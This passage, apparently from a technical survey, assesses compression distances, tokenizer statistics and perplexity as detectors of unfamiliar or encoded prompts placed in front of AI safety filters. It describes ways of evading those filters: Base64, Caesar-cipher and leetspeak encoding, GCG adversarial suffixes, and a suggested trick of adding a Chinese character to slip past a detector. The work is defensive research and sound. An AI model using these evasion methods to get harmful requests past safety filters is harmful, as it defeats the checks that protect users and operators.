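"How to make a bomb" yields 14 phrases and "How to make a cake" yields 13. They share 11 of 16 different phrases, so their distance is 1 − 11/16 = 0.31. "Best sponge recipe" and the cake prompt share 4 of 23, so their distance is 0.83. Like NCD, LZJD places the cake prompt closer to the bomb prompt than to the sponge prompt. However, nine of the 11 phrases shared by the first pair, and all four shared by the second, are single characters, so with texts this short LZJD mostly compares which letters they contain.

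The detector builds and stores each reference prompt's phrase set once. To score a new prompt, it builds that prompt's phrase set, computes the LZJD to each stored set and outputs the kth smallest distance. For large files, Raff and Nicholas speed up the comparison by converting phrases to numbers with a hash function and keeping only the 1,024 smallest, which introduces an error of about 3%. A 200-character prompt has at most 200 phrases, so this shortcut would save nothing and introduce no error.

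Comparing a prompt with a single phrase set built from the whole reference set would not work. If the combined set held 100,000 phrases, even a prompt whose 200 phrases all appeared in it would have a distance of 0.998 from it. Raff and Nicholas also warn that the small error of their shortcut does not guarantee correct matches between files of very different sizes.

The phrases also depend on where the compressor starts. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) notes that changing a single byte can change the set of phrases a lot. For example, "abababab" yields the phrases a, b, ab and aba. Without the first letter, it yields b, a, ba and bab, so the distance between these two nearly identical strings is 0.67.

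### When NCD and conditional code length agree

Hurwitz and colleagues proved that NCD and conditional code length pick the same closest reference if all the references have the same compressed length, L. For a prompt x and a reference s, the conditional code length is C(sx) − L, and the NCD is (C(sx) − m)/M, where m is the smaller and M the larger of L and C(x). For a given prompt, L, m and M are the same for every reference, so both measures rank the references by C(sx).

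If the lengths differ, the order can too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt compresses to 60 bytes alone:

| Reference | Alone (bytes) | With the prompt (bytes) | Conditional code length | NCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 80 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Long | 100 | 135 | 35 | 0.75 |

The prompt adds fewer bytes after the long reference, but its NCD to the short one is lower.

The theorem is of limited use for detection because it is about ranking references for one prompt, while a detector has to rank prompts. For example, suppose a single reference compresses to 100 bytes. One prompt takes 40 bytes alone and adds 30 after the reference, while another takes 80 alone and adds 50. Conditional code length ranks the second prompt as stranger (50 against 30), but NCD ranks the first as stranger (0.90 against 0.70). The two scores are therefore not interchangeable even when reference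 lengths are equal, and a threshold or an AUROC for one is a poor guide to the other.

### A Base64 prompt and the problem of length

In an example with invented byte counts, an ordinary 200-character request adds 70 bytes to the compressed reference set, or 70 × 8/200 = 2.8 bits per character. The same request in Base64 has 268 characters, because Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters. It adds 190 bytes, or 5.7 bits per character. A threshold of 4 bits per character would flag the encoded request and pass the plain one.

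Base64 uses 64 symbols, so a character carries at most 6 bits, and a compressed size of 5.7 bits per character means the compressor found almost nothing to reuse. Even a reference set with some Base64 in it might not help much, because the same word can be encoded as three different strings, depending on where it falls within the groups of three bytes.

The total number of added bytes would have been enough to tell these two prompts apart, but not prompts of very different lengths. The next table adds two more invented prompts and shows each prompt's length when compressed alone, excluding fixed bytes, and the ratio of added bytes to that length.

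| Prompt | Characters | Bytes added | Bits per character | Bytes alone | Added ÷ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 70 | 2.8 | 130 | 0.54 |
| The same in Base64 | 268 | 190 | 5.7 | 200 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary but long | 1,000 | 310 | 2.5 | 500 | 0.62 |
| "zq" repeated 100 times | 200 | 12 | 0.5 | 13 | 0.92 |

The long ordinary prompt looks stranger than the Base64 one by total bytes. Bits per character corrects this, but makes the repeated "zq" look like the most familiar prompt, since any repetitive text compresses well. The ratio in the last column measures how much the reference set helped. The reference set saved almost nothing on "zq", so the ratio is high. However, the ratio also rises for long texts, because they contain more repetition and compress better alone, which leaves less for the reference set to save.

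Bits per character is also coarse for short prompts. One byte more or less in the compressed size of a 20-character prompt changes its score by 0.4. In a long prompt, averaging can hide a strange passage. If 1,900 ordinary characters take 2.5 bits each and 100 strange ones take 6, the average is 2.7, which is lower than the score of the ordinary short prompt.

Wang and colleagues report both the total and the average because the total depends on length. A large total suggests that the reference data contains nothing similar, but a very long sequence can also reach it, so a short sequence with the same total is more suspicious. An operator could likewise flag prompts that are extreme on either measure, or compare each prompt only with ordinary prompts of about the same length.

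Normalizing embedding vectors, or scaling them all to the same length, can greatly improve detection. Sun and colleagues found that familiar images had longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, which inflated the distances between familiar images. Normalization cut the share of unfamiliar images that the detector missed by 61 percentage points.

### Safe prompts, unsafe prompts or both

A safety filter learns from both safe and unsafe prompts, so a reference set meant to represent its training data needs both. If the set holds only safe prompts, the detector measures how much a prompt differs from ordinary use, so it flags known attacks that the filter already handles along with new ones. A set of only unsafe prompts is the worst choice, because the detector then treats known attacks as familiar and ordinary requests as unfamiliar.

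*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference set of only safe prompts. Its detector, T3, uses embeddings instead of compression. It compares a prompt's embeddings from three models with those of about 40,000 harmless instructions and treats unusual prompts as possible threats. Developers therefore don't have to collect attacks or guess what new ones will look like.

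The better of T3's two versions reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99 on six collections of toxic and hateful text. Those collections are mostly social media posts and online comments, while the safe examples are instructions to an assistant, so T3 may partly have detected the difference in the type of text. The two versions reached only 0.61 and 0.73 on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, and 0.58 and 0.68 on XSTest, where unsafe prompts closely resemble safe ones. But the type of text can't fully explain the high scores, since T3 also scored 0.96 to 0.97 on the harmful instructions in the AdvBench benchmark.

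A compressor is likely to have more trouble with such prompts because it compares wording. If the reference set contains many baking questions, the compressor can encode the bomb prompt in few bits.

Operators who did not train the filter may not have its training data. They can use public prompts as the reference set instead, but the score then measures distance from those prompts, which may be quite different from the data the filter was trained on.

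### How many prompts, and what the window does to them

With embeddings, a small reference set can be enough. When Sun and colleagues cut theirs from roughly 1,000 images per class to 10, and k from 1,000 to 10, the share of unfamiliar images misclassified as familiar rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.9 with 1,000 safe prompts.

These numbers probably don't apply to compression. An embedding model places "Best sponge recipe" near "How to make a cake" because it learned about both in training. But gzip uses only the strings it is given, so the reference set has to include the different ways of wording a request.

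The gzip window holds only about 160 prompts of 200 characters. Adding more can make the detector worse, because new prompts at the end push earlier ones out of the window.

One remedy is to split the reference set into groups that each fit in the window. A thousand prompts of that length make about seven groups. The detector compresses x after each group and keeps the smallest number of added bytes, since a prompt is familiar if any group helps to encode it. For classifiers, Hurwitz and colleagues describe the same idea as a setting called compressors per class. The number of groups can range from one, with all the examples in a single text, to one per prompt, which makes the method a search for the single nearest prompt. Groups of equal compressed size would also meet the condition under which NCD and conditional code length agree on the closest group.

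The other remedies are a trained dictionary, which picks out common strings from the whole set, and a compressor with a longer reach.

### Why the closest class is not enough

An operator who stores safe and unsafe prompts as two separate texts can also use them as a classifier. The usual rule, which Hurwitz and colleagues set out, is to compress x after each class and choose the class for which it adds fewer bytes. This rule always names a class, however badly the prompt fits both:

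| Prompt (invented numbers) | Bytes added after safe prompts | Bytes added after unsafe prompts | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 95 | Safe |
| Borderline | 72 | 70 | Unsafe |
| Base64 | 190 | 188 | Unsafe |

The classifier labels the Base64 prompt unsafe because of a two-byte difference, although neither class's examples helped to encode it. To flag prompts that fit neither class, the detector has to put a threshold on the smaller of the two byte counts, after adjusting for length. The difference between the counts can't identify these prompts, because it is two bytes for both the borderline prompt, which resembles many examples of each class, and the Base64 prompt, which resembles none.

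## Results from text, malware, logs and network traffic

Most published results for compression come from classification, in which a program is given labelled examples of every class, such as spam and legitimate mail. In anomaly detection, the program is given only examples of normal data and must pick out whatever differs from them. Detecting unfamiliar prompts is much closer to anomaly detection, so good classification results are only indirect evidence that compression can do it.

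Classification is also less sensitive than anomaly detection to features that increase a text's compressed size in general, such as length or odd spelling. These features raise the byte counts for all classes, so their effect largely cancels out when the counts are compared. An anomaly detector has only one count, so it can't remove the effect by comparison.

### Gzip against BERT

*“Low-Resource” Text Classification* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drew wide attention to compression with a 14-line Python classifier. The classifier computes the gzip-based NCD between a new text and every labelled example, then assigns the most common label among the nearest few, usually two. The paper reports an accuracy of 0.937 on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. BERT, a neural language model with 109 million parameters, reached 0.944 after training on the same articles.

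More surprisingly, gzip also appeared to beat BERT on five datasets that Jiang and colleagues called out-of-distribution: news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi, Swahili and romanised Chinese, and Filipino messages about dengue fever. They used the term to mean only that BERT's pretraining had not included such texts. The gzip classifier had thousands of labelled examples from each dataset, including 17,014 Kinyarwanda articles, so the test texts were in-distribution for it. The experiment shows that gzip can classify text in a language without any pretraining, but it did not test whether gzip can detect unfamiliar inputs.

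The reported accuracies were also too high because of how the evaluation handled ties. The two nearest neighbours often have different labels, such as "sport" and "business". The evaluation counted these ties as correct if either label was right, but a real classifier has to choose one without knowing the answer. The published figure is in effect how often at least one of the two neighbours has the right label.

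Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the results in two fair ways, by breaking ties at random and by using only the nearest example. The table shows the nearest-example results, in which gzip scores slightly higher. Opitz also tested two methods that ignore word order. The first drops words of three letters or fewer, treats each text as a set of words, and measures the distance between two texts as one minus the share of words they have in common. The second is a linear classifier trained on word counts.

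| Dataset | gzip, lenient ties | gzip, nearest example | Word sets, nearest example | Trained word counts | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 0.891 | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.838 |
| Kirundi news | 0.905 | 0.858 | 0.870 | 0.899 | 0.879 |
| Swahili news | 0.927 | 0.850 | 0.841 | 0.899 | 0.897 |
| 20News (newsgroup posts) | 0.685 | 0.607 | 0.619 | 0.853 | 0.868 |
| Ohsumed (medical abstracts) | 0.484 | 0.362 | 0.385 | 0.681 | 0.741 |
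| R8 (Reuters news, 8 topics) | 0.954 | 0.915 | 0.930 | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| R52 (Reuters news, 52 topics) | 0.892 | 0.851 | 0.867 | 0.949 | 0.960 |
| Mean | 0.820 | 0.754 | 0.765 | 0.878 | 0.881 |

Gzip's lead over BERT disappears in all three African languages. The Filipino result is invalid because the training and test texts appear to have been identical, presumably through a loading error. The only remaining result is for romanised Chinese news, which Opitz did not recalculate.

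The comparison with word sets weakens the case for gzip more than the lost lead over BERT does. Counting shared words is about as simple as a text distance can be, and it did better than gzip on six of the seven datasets. Word counting also has some of the same blind spots as gzip. "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" share one of three longer words, for a distance of 0.67, while the cake prompt and "Best sponge recipe" share none, for a distance of 1. So gzip gains little here from matching strings instead of words.

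Gzip is more competitive when labelled examples are scarce, but it still isn't the obvious choice. With five examples per class, it scored 0.340 on Kinyarwanda news and 0.426 on Swahili news, compared with BERT's 0.240 and 0.396. On Kirundi news, it scored 0.350 and BERT scored 0.386. The trained word counts did much better than both, scoring 0.461, 0.639 and 0.596 respectively.

### News and malware in a fairer comparison

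Hurwitz and colleagues ran a broader comparison, varying the compressor, the distance measure and the rule for choosing a class. Their conventional baselines were a nearest-neighbour search and two linear classifiers. These used words and word pairs as features for AG News, and four-byte sequences for Drebin, a collection of Android malware. The table gives the best accuracy among the compression methods and among the baselines.

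| Training examples | AG News, compression | AG News, baseline | Drebin, compression | Drebin, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per class | 0.344 | 0.314 | 0.396 | 0.181 |
| 5 per class | 0.426 | 0.436 | 0.702 | 0.436 |
| 10 per class | 0.513 | 0.509 | 0.766 | 0.540 |
| 1,000 in total | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.807 | 0.683 |
| All | 0.906 | 0.927 | 0.936 | 0.852 |

On news, compression and word counts perform similarly, with word counts slightly ahead when there is plenty of training data. On malware, compression scores higher at every training-set size, by up to 0.27. These results use each method's best setting, which favours compression because it had more settings to choose from. The baselines are also simple methods, not specialised malware detectors. Still, a gap of 0.2 or more with few examples is too large to be explained by a lucky choice of settings.

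The settings can matter a lot. With the same amount of training data, the best alternative to the popular combination of gzip, NCD and one nearest neighbour scored 0.170 higher on AG News but only 0.013 higher on Drebin. Conditional code length was the best method for all of AG News.

With gzip, that method does much worse. *Less is More* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the gzip paper, reports a score of 0.745 using the full AG News training set. The likely reason is that gzip's window holds only about 140 of these articles, while each topic has about 30,000. Some of the compressors Hurwitz and colleagues used can draw on far more of the reference text. The most practical lesson from the text experiments is probably that a detector with a large reference set needs a compressor that can use much more of it than gzip can.

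The evidence on whether stronger compression improves accuracy is mixed. When Hurwitz and colleagues raised zstandard's compression level from 3 to 15, accuracy improved in 82 of 110 configurations, though only by 0.016 on average. But bz2 compressed AG News more than gzip did (2.57 bits per character versus 3.38), yet was the least accurate of the four compressors Jiang and colleagues compared on that dataset. Compressed size is a poor guide to accuracy, so an operator would have to test compressors on the detection task itself.

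### Spam, web requests and generated domain names

Spam filtering is closer to safety filtering, because spammers try to get past the filter. In *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models* (2006), Bratko, Cormack and colleagues built one compression model from spam and another from legitimate mail, and gave each new message the label of the model that compressed it better.

The spam study used two compressors, neither of which was gzip. The first, prediction by partial matching (PPM), predicts each character from the few characters before it, using counts of what followed them in the training text. If the next character never appeared in that context, PPM falls back on a shorter one. The second compressor predicts one bit at a time. Both kept updating their models while processing a message, so a phrase that a spammer repeated ten times did not count ten times as much.

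On a large public collection of email, the compression filters missed 1.2% to 1.8% of spam while wrongly flagging 1 in 1,000 legitimate messages. Six established filters missed 2.6% to 6.9% at the same false positive rate. This is the best result for compression on ordinary text, and the false positive rate is low enough for real use. However, the result depended on labelled examples of both spam and legitimate mail.

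Bratko and colleagues also altered the text in the way spammers do to evade filters that count words, and found that the compression models still performed well. A filter that counts words treats "v1agra" as a new word, whereas a character model can still match "agra" and the text around it. This robustness could be a drawback in a detector of unfamiliar prompts, because a lightly misspelled copy of a known attack would look familiar even if the misspelling were enough to get it past the safety filter.

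de la Torre-Abaitua, Lago-Fernández and Arroyo (2019), in *A compression based framework for the detection of anomalies in heterogeneous data*, describe their work as anomaly detection, but it too is classification with labelled examples of both classes. They packed part of the examples into up to 160 reference files, each from a single class. For each remaining text, they used gzip to compute the bytes it added after each file, divided by its compressed length alone. A standard classifier, a support vector machine, then learned from these ratios which texts belonged to which class.

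| Task | Average length of each class (characters) | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or malicious web requests | 139 and 152 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Normal or spam text messages | 72 and 139 | 0.904 | 0.96 |
| Real or machine-generated domain names | 15 and 20 | 0.941 | 0.98 |
| Positive or negative tweets | 74 and 75 | 0.767 | 0.849 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 1,325 and 1,295 | 0.859 | 0.93 |

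The researchers say these results are mostly a little below the best in the literature, which they consider acceptable for one method used on everything. The result for domain names is the most surprising, since strings of 15 to 20 characters give gzip almost nothing to compress. Malware generates such names to hide the servers that control it, and many are random letters, like "ofdhiydrrttpblp.com", which share few fragments with real names. Compression can evidently work on short strings when the two classes differ in spelling.

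Length may explain part of the method's success on spam and domain names. Spam messages were almost twice as long as normal ones on average, and the ratio of added bytes to the bytes a text takes when compressed alone changes with length, even for texts of the same kind. The method did worst on tweets, where the two classes were equally long. It had about a thousand times as many tweets as text messages, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the poor result.

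Meyers and colleagues tested NCD on text messages, tweets by suspected bots, and two collections of network and system records, with equal numbers of benign and malicious examples. They turned the distances into a kernel, a similarity measure that classifiers other than nearest neighbours can use. This usually improved accuracy, and NCD did at least as well as older string measures such as edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. Each test used only 200 held-out samples. The comparison also left out word counts, which did very well in Opitz's experiments, so it does not show whether NCD is a good choice for text.

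### With only normal data

Far fewer studies have trained a compressor on normal data alone. Hurwitz and colleagues trace compression-based anomaly detection to 2004 work by Keogh, Lonardi and Ratanamahatana, who used zip and the CDM distance. Wang and colleagues ran the clearest test, looking for faults and attacks in program records.

Two of their tests concerned real software bugs. In the first, they recorded the web server lighttpd as it handled 500 requests correctly, then compressed the record into a grammar. They used this to score the records of 1,000 new requests, two of which had failed because of a timing bug. The second test did the same with memcached, a program that stores data for quick reuse, where three of 1,003 requests were faulty. Two further tests used published traces of system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system. The anomalies in these traces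 were processes that an attacker had exploited, two running the screen lock xlock and three running the domain-name server named.

Each score is the number of symbols that a sequence adds to the grammar, either in total or per entry in the sequence:

| Program | Total, anomalous | Total, highest normal | Per entry, anomalous | Per entry, highest normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighttpd | 41 and 41 | 3 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
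| memcached | 27, 27 and 27 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.009 |
| xlock | 176 and 183 | 776 | 0.37 and 0.38 | 0.11 |
| named | 24, 70 and 90 | 322 | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.03 |

(The attack recordings for named contained two more processes, which scored almost nothing. They had only started the server and were not themselves under attack.)

In all four tests, every anomaly had a higher score per entry than every normal sequence. The same was true of total scores only for the two bugs. In the attack traces, a normal process had the highest total, which supports adjusting a detector's score for length.

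These results are successes at out-of-distribution detection, because the compressor's training data contained no bugs or attacks. But there were only ten anomalies, and xlock had only ten normal sequences for comparison. Wang and colleagues also ranked the sequences and reported the top few instead of setting a threshold in advance, so the results don't include a false positive rate.

In *Analyzing Worms and Network Traffic using Compression*, Wehner sorted worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves, into families of related versions. Wehner used bzip2 to compute the normalized compression distance between each worm and all the others, then assigned the worm to the family of its nearest neighbour. If that neighbour was at a distance of 0.65 or more, the worm counted as unknown. The same rule can be used to score a prompt by its distance to the nearest reference prompt.

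In one test with 454 worms, 184 had a relative in the collection and 270 did not. The method put 106 in the right family and 13 in a wrong one, and called 335 unknown. It follows from these totals that it recognised at least 257 of the 270 worms without relatives as new, or 95%. But it also called between 65 and 78 of the other 184 unknown. Treated as a detector of new families, it had a false positive rate of 35% to 42%, which would be far too high for a filter that handles ordinary requests. (The average distance for correct matches was 0.68, above the stated cutoff, so Wehner may have used a different cutoff in this test.)

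Wehner also wrote two extensions for Snort, a program that watches network traffic for attacks. The first needs only normal traffic. It measures how well each session compresses and raises an alarm if the ratio falls outside the usual range. Encrypted SSH sessions hardly compress, so a session on the SSH port that shrinks by more than a tenth is suspicious, because an intruder may have replaced the encrypted connection with a plain command line. This check uses compressed length without a reference set, and it works because normal SSH traffic is so uniform. It suited email much less well, because messages with compressed attachments and plain text messages gave very different ratios. Wehner did not measure how many attacks the check catches.

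The second extension needs a recording of a known attack and raises an alarm when the NCD between a session and that recording is below 0.8. A repeat of the recorded attack scored 0.608 and a variant of it 0.638, while copying an entire website from the server caused no false alarms. With only one attack and one variant, this is more of a demonstration than a test. Wehner points out that an attacker could mix random data into a session to change how well it compresses.

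### Why malware and logs suit a compressor

Compression did best on data that repeat long fragments exactly. Wang and colleagues' compressor reduced a record of normal lighttpd requests from 3.3 million entries to 2,793 symbols, or one symbol for about 1,200 entries. Almost any departure from routine stands out in such a record. Gzip shrinks AG News only to about two fifths of its size, so even an ordinary article consists mostly of text that the compressor can't encode as a repeat.

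Web requests, like logs, follow a template, unlike questions that people type. In the data that de la Torre-Abaitua and colleagues used, a normal request to an online shop includes the field "precio" (price), and an attack renames it "precioA". The shop's software always writes the same field names in the same order, so the compressor can copy up to the end of "precio" but must then write out the extra letter.

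Malware repeats fragments because malware writers reuse code from one version to the next. Compression also has no strong competitor on malware. Hurwitz and colleagues note that deep learning struggles to learn useful features from executable files, whereas a Lempel-Ziv compressor finds repeated byte sequences of any length without predefined features. In text, words are already good features, and language models supply better ones.

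The advantage shrinks when a transformation hides the repeated fragments. Many worms are packed with UPX, which compresses a program but leaves it able to run, and Wehner's method grouped packed worms less accurately than unpacked ones. The problem is more extreme for images, since two handwritten digits may look alike but share few exact runs of bytes. Hurwitz and colleagues' accuracy on digits was about 0.27 when they joined images end to end. Adding the images pixel by pixel before compressing them raised it to 0.85, because similar digits then overlapped.

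The same pattern appears in text datasets. Jiang and colleagues ranked gzip against other methods on eight datasets and found that its rank worsened as the texts became harder to compress, with a correlation of 0.785. The sample is small and the ranks are based on the inflated accuracies, but the trend is consistent with the results on logs and malware.

### What carries over to prompts

Prompts have little of this regularity. The most similar dataset in these experiments is probably Yahoo Answers, which contains questions and answers written by the public on ten broad subjects. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, gzip did worse on this dataset, relative to the other methods, than on any other. It scored 0.638 against their average of 0.726, even with the lenient treatment of ties. When Opitz used only 100 examples per class and treated ties fairly, gzip scored 0.227 and a trained word-count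 method scored 0.533.

Joining the examples helped on this dataset. With 100 examples per class, Jiang and colleagues got 0.408 from conditional code length on the joined examples and 0.352 from NCD to the nearest examples. A hundred examples together may contain most of the phrases in a new question, even though any one of them is likely to share little of its wording. For a varied reference set of prompts, this favours a joined text or a trained dictionary over a search for the nearest prompt.

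Short inputs seem to be less of a problem for compression than varied ones. AG News articles average 236 characters, about the length of a short prompt, and compression classifies them by topic with an accuracy of 0.906. Topic is easy to classify, though, because articles about the same topic share names and stock phrases.

Compression has more trouble distinguishing texts by meaning. Positive and negative tweets use much the same words in much the same forms, and Opitz found that gzip, given 1,000 labelled examples of each, told them apart with an accuracy of 0.559, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A classifier trained on word counts reached 0.692. Harmful and harmless requests can be just as close in wording. Bratko and colleagues cite earlier work in which PPM was particularly good at recognising authors and dialects but only fair at recognising topics and genres. This also suggests that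 compression picks up how something is written more readily than what it is about.

A detector of unfamiliar prompts only has to detect that a prompt differs from the reference set, not judge whether it is harmful, so the result on tweets does not rule out such a detector. Many unfamiliar prompts do differ in their strings, because they come from another source, follow another template or use another language. The results on web requests, domain names and logs give some grounds for optimism about detecting these prompts, but not about detecting a new kind of harmful request in everyday English, for which the result on tweets is a better guide.

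These results come from other tasks, so applying them to AI safety filters is an inference. No published study appears to have tested NCD or conditional code length in front of a refusal or moderation model. Hurwitz and colleagues list 19 compression-based methods, published over some 25 years, and none deals with prompts to AI systems or moderation.

Such a test would not be hard to run. An experimenter could, for instance, hold out one of Fomin's 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts and treat it as unfamiliar. The compressor would use the remaining datasets as its reference set and score the held-out prompts alongside new prompts from the familiar datasets. Opitz's results suggest including a plain word-set distance in the comparison, since a compressor that can't beat it adds little. The experimenter would also need to record how the safety filter classifies each prompt, since filters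 often classify unfamiliar prompts correctly.

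## Tokenizers and language models as compressors

A compressor such as gzip can reuse only text from the reference set or from the prompt itself. Tokenizers and language models draw on patterns from a much larger training corpus, so a detector that uses them needs no reference set. Most AI systems already run both on every prompt, so detection adds little computation. But such a detector measures how far a prompt is from the tokenizer's or language model's training data, which may be very different from the safety filter's.

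### Byte-pair encoding

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the units that a language model processes. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary from a large sample of text:

1. Start with single bytes as tokens.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often and add the merged pair to the vocabulary.
3. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

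Suppose the sample is "cake make bake". The pair "ak" occurs three times, so the first merge creates the token "ak". The second merge joins "ak" and "e" to make "ake". The tokenizer now splits "cake" into two tokens, "c" and "ake". It splits the reversed word, "ekac", into four, because that word contains neither "ak" nor "ake".

A BPE vocabulary works much like a trained zstandard dictionary, because each token stands for a stored string. The average number of characters per token is therefore a compression ratio, and it falls when a text contains few of those strings.

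*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher that shifts each letter three places along the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so it takes 17.6 bits to identify each one. The original passage therefore takes 3.7 bits per character and the ciphered version 8.4, which is more than the 8 bits per character of uncompressed text.

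### A threshold on characters per token

Attackers sometimes encode a harmful request because a safety filter may fail to decode it while the AI system behind the filter still can. Zychlinski and Kainan's detector flags a prompt as encoded if its average number of characters per token falls below a threshold.

The test used about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets. The researchers encoded each prompt in five ways: as binary digits, in Base64, with the Caesar cipher, backwards, and in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits ("l33t" for "leet"). They then looked for the best threshold for each of four tokenizers. The last column below follows from the paper's figures but is not in the paper.

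| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each other encoding | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1.2% |

With each tokenizer, the detector is equally accurate on Base64, binary, Caesar and leetspeak, probably because it caught practically every prompt in these encodings and its only errors were false alarms on the same ordinary prompts each time. If so, the false positive rate is twice the error rate, since ordinary prompts make up half of each comparison. Reversed text is a little harder to detect, perhaps because it keeps some common short strings.

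Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds on the same prompts that they used to measure accuracy, and they describe no held-out set. This can hardly have inflated the results much, given a single threshold and some 120,000 prompts. The choice of ordinary prompts matters more, because they include questions about a video game, science topics and ethical dilemmas, but none of the seven datasets is a collection of code. The many punctuation marks, abbreviations and short variable names in code may lower its characters per token, so the false positive rate on programming questions could be much higher than 1%.

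Other languages are a known problem. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic prompts have so few characters per token that the threshold no longer separates them from encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan's remedy is to run a second tokenizer, from the older and mostly English model GPT-2. Its vocabulary has few tokens for Chinese or Arabic characters, so it often splits one character into several tokens. A three-character Chinese greeting, for example, takes six. Decoding each token separately yields at least one character, often just a placeholder, so the decoded pieces are longer in total than the original text:

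total length of the separately decoded tokens / length of the prompt.

This ratio is 1 for English, whether plain or encoded, and above 1 for Chinese and Arabic, so a detector can recognise those scripts before it applies the threshold. However, Zychlinski and Kainan did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic, or any Latin-alphabet language other than English. If the detector exempts every prompt with a ratio above 1, an attacker might evade it by adding one Chinese character to a Base64 prompt.

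Encoded text is harder to detect inside an ordinary prompt, because the ordinary part raises the average number of characters per token. Since the method works on texts as short as about three tokens, Zychlinski and Kainan propose moving a five-token window along the prompt and checking each position. They show one example in which this finds the encoded passage, but report no error rates. False alarms seem likely, because with Gemma's threshold of 2.81, five tokens must contain at least 15 characters to pass, and a phrase like "if I do it," has five tokens but only 11 characters. A usable version would need a lower threshold or a longer window.

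### How a language model compresses text

A tokenizer counts only how many pieces a text needs. A language model also estimates how likely each piece is after the ones before it, and arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a compressed file. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain the procedure with the four-letter text "AIXI":

1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. The letter A has a probability of 0.45 and gets the part from 0 to 0.45.
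2. The encoder divides that part in the same way for the second letter. After A, the letter I has a probability of 0.6, so it gets 0.6 of the width, from 0.09 to 0.36.
3. After the last letter, the encoder writes down a binary fraction that identifies the remaining interval. For "AIXI" it needs seven bits, 0101010.
4. The decoder runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way and reads off which part contains the number at each step.

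The width of the final interval equals the probability of the whole text, so a likely text leaves a wide interval that takes only a few bits to identify.

Delétang and colleagues compared language models with gzip on three kinds of data, cut into chunks of 2,048 bytes. The table gives each compressed size as a percentage of the original size. The small model has 3.2 million parameters and was trained only on Wikipedia, while Llama 2 has 7 billion and was trained on a wide range of text.

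| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech recordings | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 100.1 |
| Small model | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Llama 2 | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 |

These figures leave out the size of the models. Counting Llama 2's parameters adds about 14 gigabytes to the compressed size of each one-gigabyte dataset, so compressing a dataset this way would not save storage. Leaving out the model's size does not affect a detector, which only compares prompts with one another, because the size is the same for all of them.

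The small model more than doubles the size of any data unlike Wikipedia, which makes unfamiliar data easy to spot. Llama 2's training data presumably contained almost no speech, but the model still compresses speech better than gzip does because it picks up patterns within each chunk. A powerful general model may therefore be worse at detecting unfamiliar prompts than a small one trained only on data like the filter's training data.

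### Perplexity as a measure of complexity

Perplexity is computed from the same code length, averaged per token. If a model encodes a text in b bits per token on average, its perplexity on that text is 2 to the power b. A perplexity of 32, or 5 bits per token, means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 32 equally likely tokens. Since compressed length bounds Kolmogorov complexity from above, up to a constant, perplexity can be used to estimate complexity per token.

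The averaging can hide what a tokenizer detects, however. The cost of a text in bits per character depends on both measures:

bits per character = log₂(perplexity) / characters per token.

Suppose the plain and ciphered versions of King's speech both had a perplexity of 32, or 5 bits per token. The plain version would take 5/4.8 = 1.0 bits per character and the ciphered one 5/2.1 = 2.4. A perplexity filter would give them the same score, even though the ciphered version takes more than twice as many bits.

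Zychlinski and Kainan computed perplexity with three small language models and found that perplexity alone did not clearly separate ordinary prompts from encoded ones, but perplexity combined with characters per token did. For example, text in binary digits takes many tokens, but each token is easy to predict because there are few possibilities.

The tokenizer also affects how well a model compresses. When Delétang and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia with different tokenizers, their largest model compressed the text to 6.4% of its size with single characters as tokens and to 9.0% with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. For the smallest model, the 20,000-token vocabulary was better (19.3% against 22.9%). Longer tokens reduce the number of predictions but make each one harder. Perplexities from models with different tokenizers are therefore not comparable, and an operator who changes the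 model needs a new threshold.

### The perplexity filters of 2023

Perplexity became a popular defence in 2023, after researchers found that an automated search could produce strings that make a model answer harmful requests. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to a request and keeps swapping tokens until the model complies. The suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a language model assigns them a very low probability.

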